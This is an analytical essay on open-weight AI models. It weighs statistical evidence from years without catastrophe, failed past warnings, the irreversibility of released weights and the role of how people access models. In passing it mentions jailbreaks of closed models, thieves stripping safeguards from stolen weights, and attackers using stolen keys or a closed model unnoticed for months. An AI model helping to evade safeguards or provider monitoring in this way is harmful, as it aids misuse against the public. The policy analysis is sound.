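Marginal risk is still the right measure for deciding whether blocking a particular release would make people safer, but a government cannot use it to decide whether the risk that has already accumulated is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that mature safety-critical industries instead judge systems by fixed criteria against a stable baseline. AI developers would find that hard to copy, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to measure their total probability well.

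### What three quiet years can rule out

If catastrophes happen at random at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*λT*). That chance is 5% when *λ* is about 3/*T*, so *T* years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above that, at the usual 95% confidence level.

About 2.8 years passed between the LLaMA leak in March 2023 and the end of 2025, so the upper limit is about 1.1 catastrophes a year. Even if open models caused one a year on average, there would be a 6% chance of seeing none in that period. Including the months without a catastrophe up to early December 2026 lowers the limit only to 0.8 a year, and lowering it to one a century would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

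Hardly anyone believes that the true rate is close to one a year, so a more useful comparison is between two rates that reasonable people might defend. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that open models carry a 5% or a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. Three quiet years have a probability of 0.95³, or 85.7%, in the first case and 0.999³, or 99.7%, in the second. The reader's belief in the higher figure should become

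0.857 / (0.857 + 0.997) = 0.46

The reader's belief in the higher figure has fallen from 50% to 46%, and it would take about 44 years without a catastrophe to reduce it to 10%. This conclusion does not depend much on starting at even odds, since a reader who began by giving the higher figure a 10% chance would end at about 9%. Neither reader has learned much about which figure is right, although a fiftyfold difference in yearly risk ought to matter a great deal to policy.

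A lack of reported harm is much stronger evidence against predictions of frequent harm than against predictions of rare harm, provided that someone would have noticed the harm. Suppose a forecaster expected open models to cause ten serious attacks a year, and a reader thought this forecast and a forecast of no attacks were equally likely to be right. The table shows how three years without a known attack should change the reader's belief.

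| Chance that each attack comes to light | Known attacks expected in three years | Chance of none | Belief in the forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 10% | 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 74% | 43% |

The absence of detected attacks discredits the forecast even if investigators detect only one attack in ten, but it is very weak evidence if they detect one in a hundred. These figures assume that the chance of detecting each attack is independent of the others. If all the attackers use self-hosted models in ways that investigators cannot see, investigators will miss them all, and the absence of detected attacks will be weaker evidence than the table suggests.

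The detection rate to assume depends on the type of harm. People would notice a mass poisoning or a long power cut even if they never learned which model the attacker used. The absence of reported disasters is therefore good evidence that the open models of 2023 to 2025 were not causing them frequently. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence about private scams, the kind of misuse for which Narayanan and Kapoor's 2023 test needed a good detection rate. Even perfect detection could not rule out a catastrophe risk of a few per cent a year, because a risk that small would probably have produced no catastrophe over this period.

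### Why weak models were a poor test

All these calculations assume a constant rate, which is unrealistic when the models keep improving. A simple correction is to split the rate into the number of people who try to cause a catastrophe each year and each person's chance of success. If ten people try and each has a one in 10,000 chance, the yearly risk is 0.1%. If a better model raises that chance to one in 200, the risk is 5%. The two rates the reader was choosing between could therefore both be correct, one for 2024 and the other for 2027.

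The second figure counts only the years in which a sufficiently capable open model was available. If open models became able to give novices serious help with biology around the end of 2025, as their usual lag suggests, there had been about one such year by December 2026, and the upper limit is three catastrophes a year. GLM-5.3 had been out for about four months, which gives a limit of about nine a year. These limits are so high that the record contains almost no statistical information about the models that worry people most.

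Earlier years do provide some evidence about the other half of the calculation, the number of people who try. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay by a writer who is neutral about open release, cites the incompetence of most bioterrorists as a reason for comfort. The median number of deaths in the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. That is a good reason to expect the next attack to fail, but the median doesn't reflect the worst cases. If 99 attacks kill nobody and the hundredth kills a million people, the median is still zero, while the average is 10,000. A capable model might also make attackers less incompetent.

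### Warnings that did not come true

Supporters of open release can point to a long run of warnings. Each was followed by nothing very dramatic, and the feared threshold then seemed to move to the next model. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, the senators wrote to Meta about LLaMA in 2023, and R1 caused alarm in early 2025. In 2026, a month after GLM-5.3 came out, Lambert still found little public evidence of great change.

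Meanwhile, people benefited from open models. Bengio and colleagues mention models adapted for minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes, and Casper and colleagues credit R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model nearly as capable as the best. Restrictions would have put some of these benefits at risk. NTIA pointed out that restrictions might also achieve little if other countries kept releasing models, and the strongest open models of 2026 came from Chinese companies.

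How much the failed warnings should count against the people who gave them depends on how confident those people were. Suppose someone had given each of five releases a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe. If those estimates were right, there was only a 3% chance that none of the releases would do so, so it would be sensible to stop listening to that person. With estimates of 5%, the chance of no catastrophe would be 77%. Most people who gave warnings did not state a probability, so their critics can treat them as more confident than their defenders do.

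Some of the warnings were also about models that did not exist yet. The Llama 2 hackathon tested a model from 2023, but the conclusion drawn from it concerned more capable models, so three years without a catastrophe do not count against it. But if a warning always applies to the next model, no evidence can ever disprove it. Supporters of openness can reasonably ask for a specific capability and a date, and people who refuse to give them do not deserve much deference.

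### Weights that nobody can take back

The release of an open model can't be undone, which is a better argument against releasing dangerous models than past warnings are. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls the open release of models with dangerous capabilities a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Suppose a model adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of catastrophe. A closed model that the company withdrew after three months would add about 0.25 points in total, while an open model that stayed equally dangerous for ten years would add almost 10.

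An old model may not stay equally dangerous for ten years. That figure is probably too high for hacking, because software companies fix the flaws the model can find and attackers move to better models. The danger declines more slowly in biology, where no quick equivalent of a security update exists and vaccines and stockpiles take years to prepare.

The expected harm from an open model could be enormous even if the probability of catastrophe were very low. By some estimates, COVID-19 killed about 30 million people. If an open model raised the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by just 0.1 percentage points, expected deaths would rise by 30,000 a year. Yet there would be a 99.7% chance that the model caused no pandemic in its first three years, which would leave the record looking as it does now.

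The weak point is the 0.1%, which nobody can measure. It depends on how many people want to start a pandemic, how much practical skill they lack, and whether closed models would have refused to help them. If jailbreaks work on closed models, opening the weights adds less risk. Someone who accepts the figure might still favour release because they believe outside researchers need the weights to prevent worse dangers from later AI systems. But that risks other people's lives, and a company that profits from the release is badly placed to decide whether to take the risk.

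*Open Questions On Open Weights* recommends waiting for a small disaster, which it calls a "foreshock", before campaigning for a ban. It argues that governments dislike preparing for threats but react strongly once something has happened, so campaigning earlier would waste political effort. It expects AI to make attacks twice as deadly before making them a thousand times as deadly. The first sign might be an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one, after which governments would act.

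The author considers the strongest counterargument to be that bioterrorism may be too rare, and AI progress too fast, for a small disaster to come first. How serious this is depends on the number of attempts. Suppose open models take six months to go from giving slight help to giving decisive help. If ten people try each year, about five will try in those six months, and somebody will probably notice. If there is only one attempt every two years on average, there is a 78% chance that nobody will try in those six months, in which case the first sign will be a full-scale attack. The author expects attempts to become more common as they become easier, and thinks that hacking would alert governments anyway.

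A ban after the small disaster could stop stronger models, but it would not remove the one that caused the disaster. The plan therefore works only if the harm from that first dangerous model stays tolerable for as long as people have copies. Governments would also have to find out that an open model was involved. The essay described a scenario in which hacking causes billions of dollars in damage, followed by panic and a ban. The Binance theft did damage on that scale, but it is hard to act on as a warning because nobody has established publicly whether the thieves used an open model, a closed one or neither.

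### Access and capability

Much of the disagreement is easier to settle by asking what a model can do and how people access it, instead of whether it is open. The label "open" covers both Mistral 7B on a laptop and GLM-5.3 attacking a browser. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of open release may outweigh the risks for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. That position is compatible with the warning in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that some other models might enable acute misuse if developers opened their weights, even with safeguards.

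Several cases can be explained by how the attackers got access to a model, but not by whether the model was open or closed. The attackers behind LameHug and the FortiGate break-ins used open DeepSeek or Qwen models through services that could have cut them off. Storm-2139's customers could conceal their identities by using stolen keys to closed models, and the attacker who targeted Vietnam used Claude for nine months before Anthropic's staff noticed. A closed model protects people only to the extent that its provider watches for abuse and acts on what it finds.

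A developer can also lose control of weights it meant to restrict, as Meta did with LLaMA. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but note that some data centres may not be able to keep out the most capable attackers. Thieves would get the strongest models and could remove the safeguards, and they would have no reputation to protect.

Whether a model is open or closed still matters because it determines who decides how people access it. The developer of a closed model can begin with a few trusted users, widen access gradually and reverse the decision if something goes wrong. Once the weights are public, each user decides. Most will keep using a hosted service because it is convenient, but anyone with a strong reason to avoid monitoring can download the weights.
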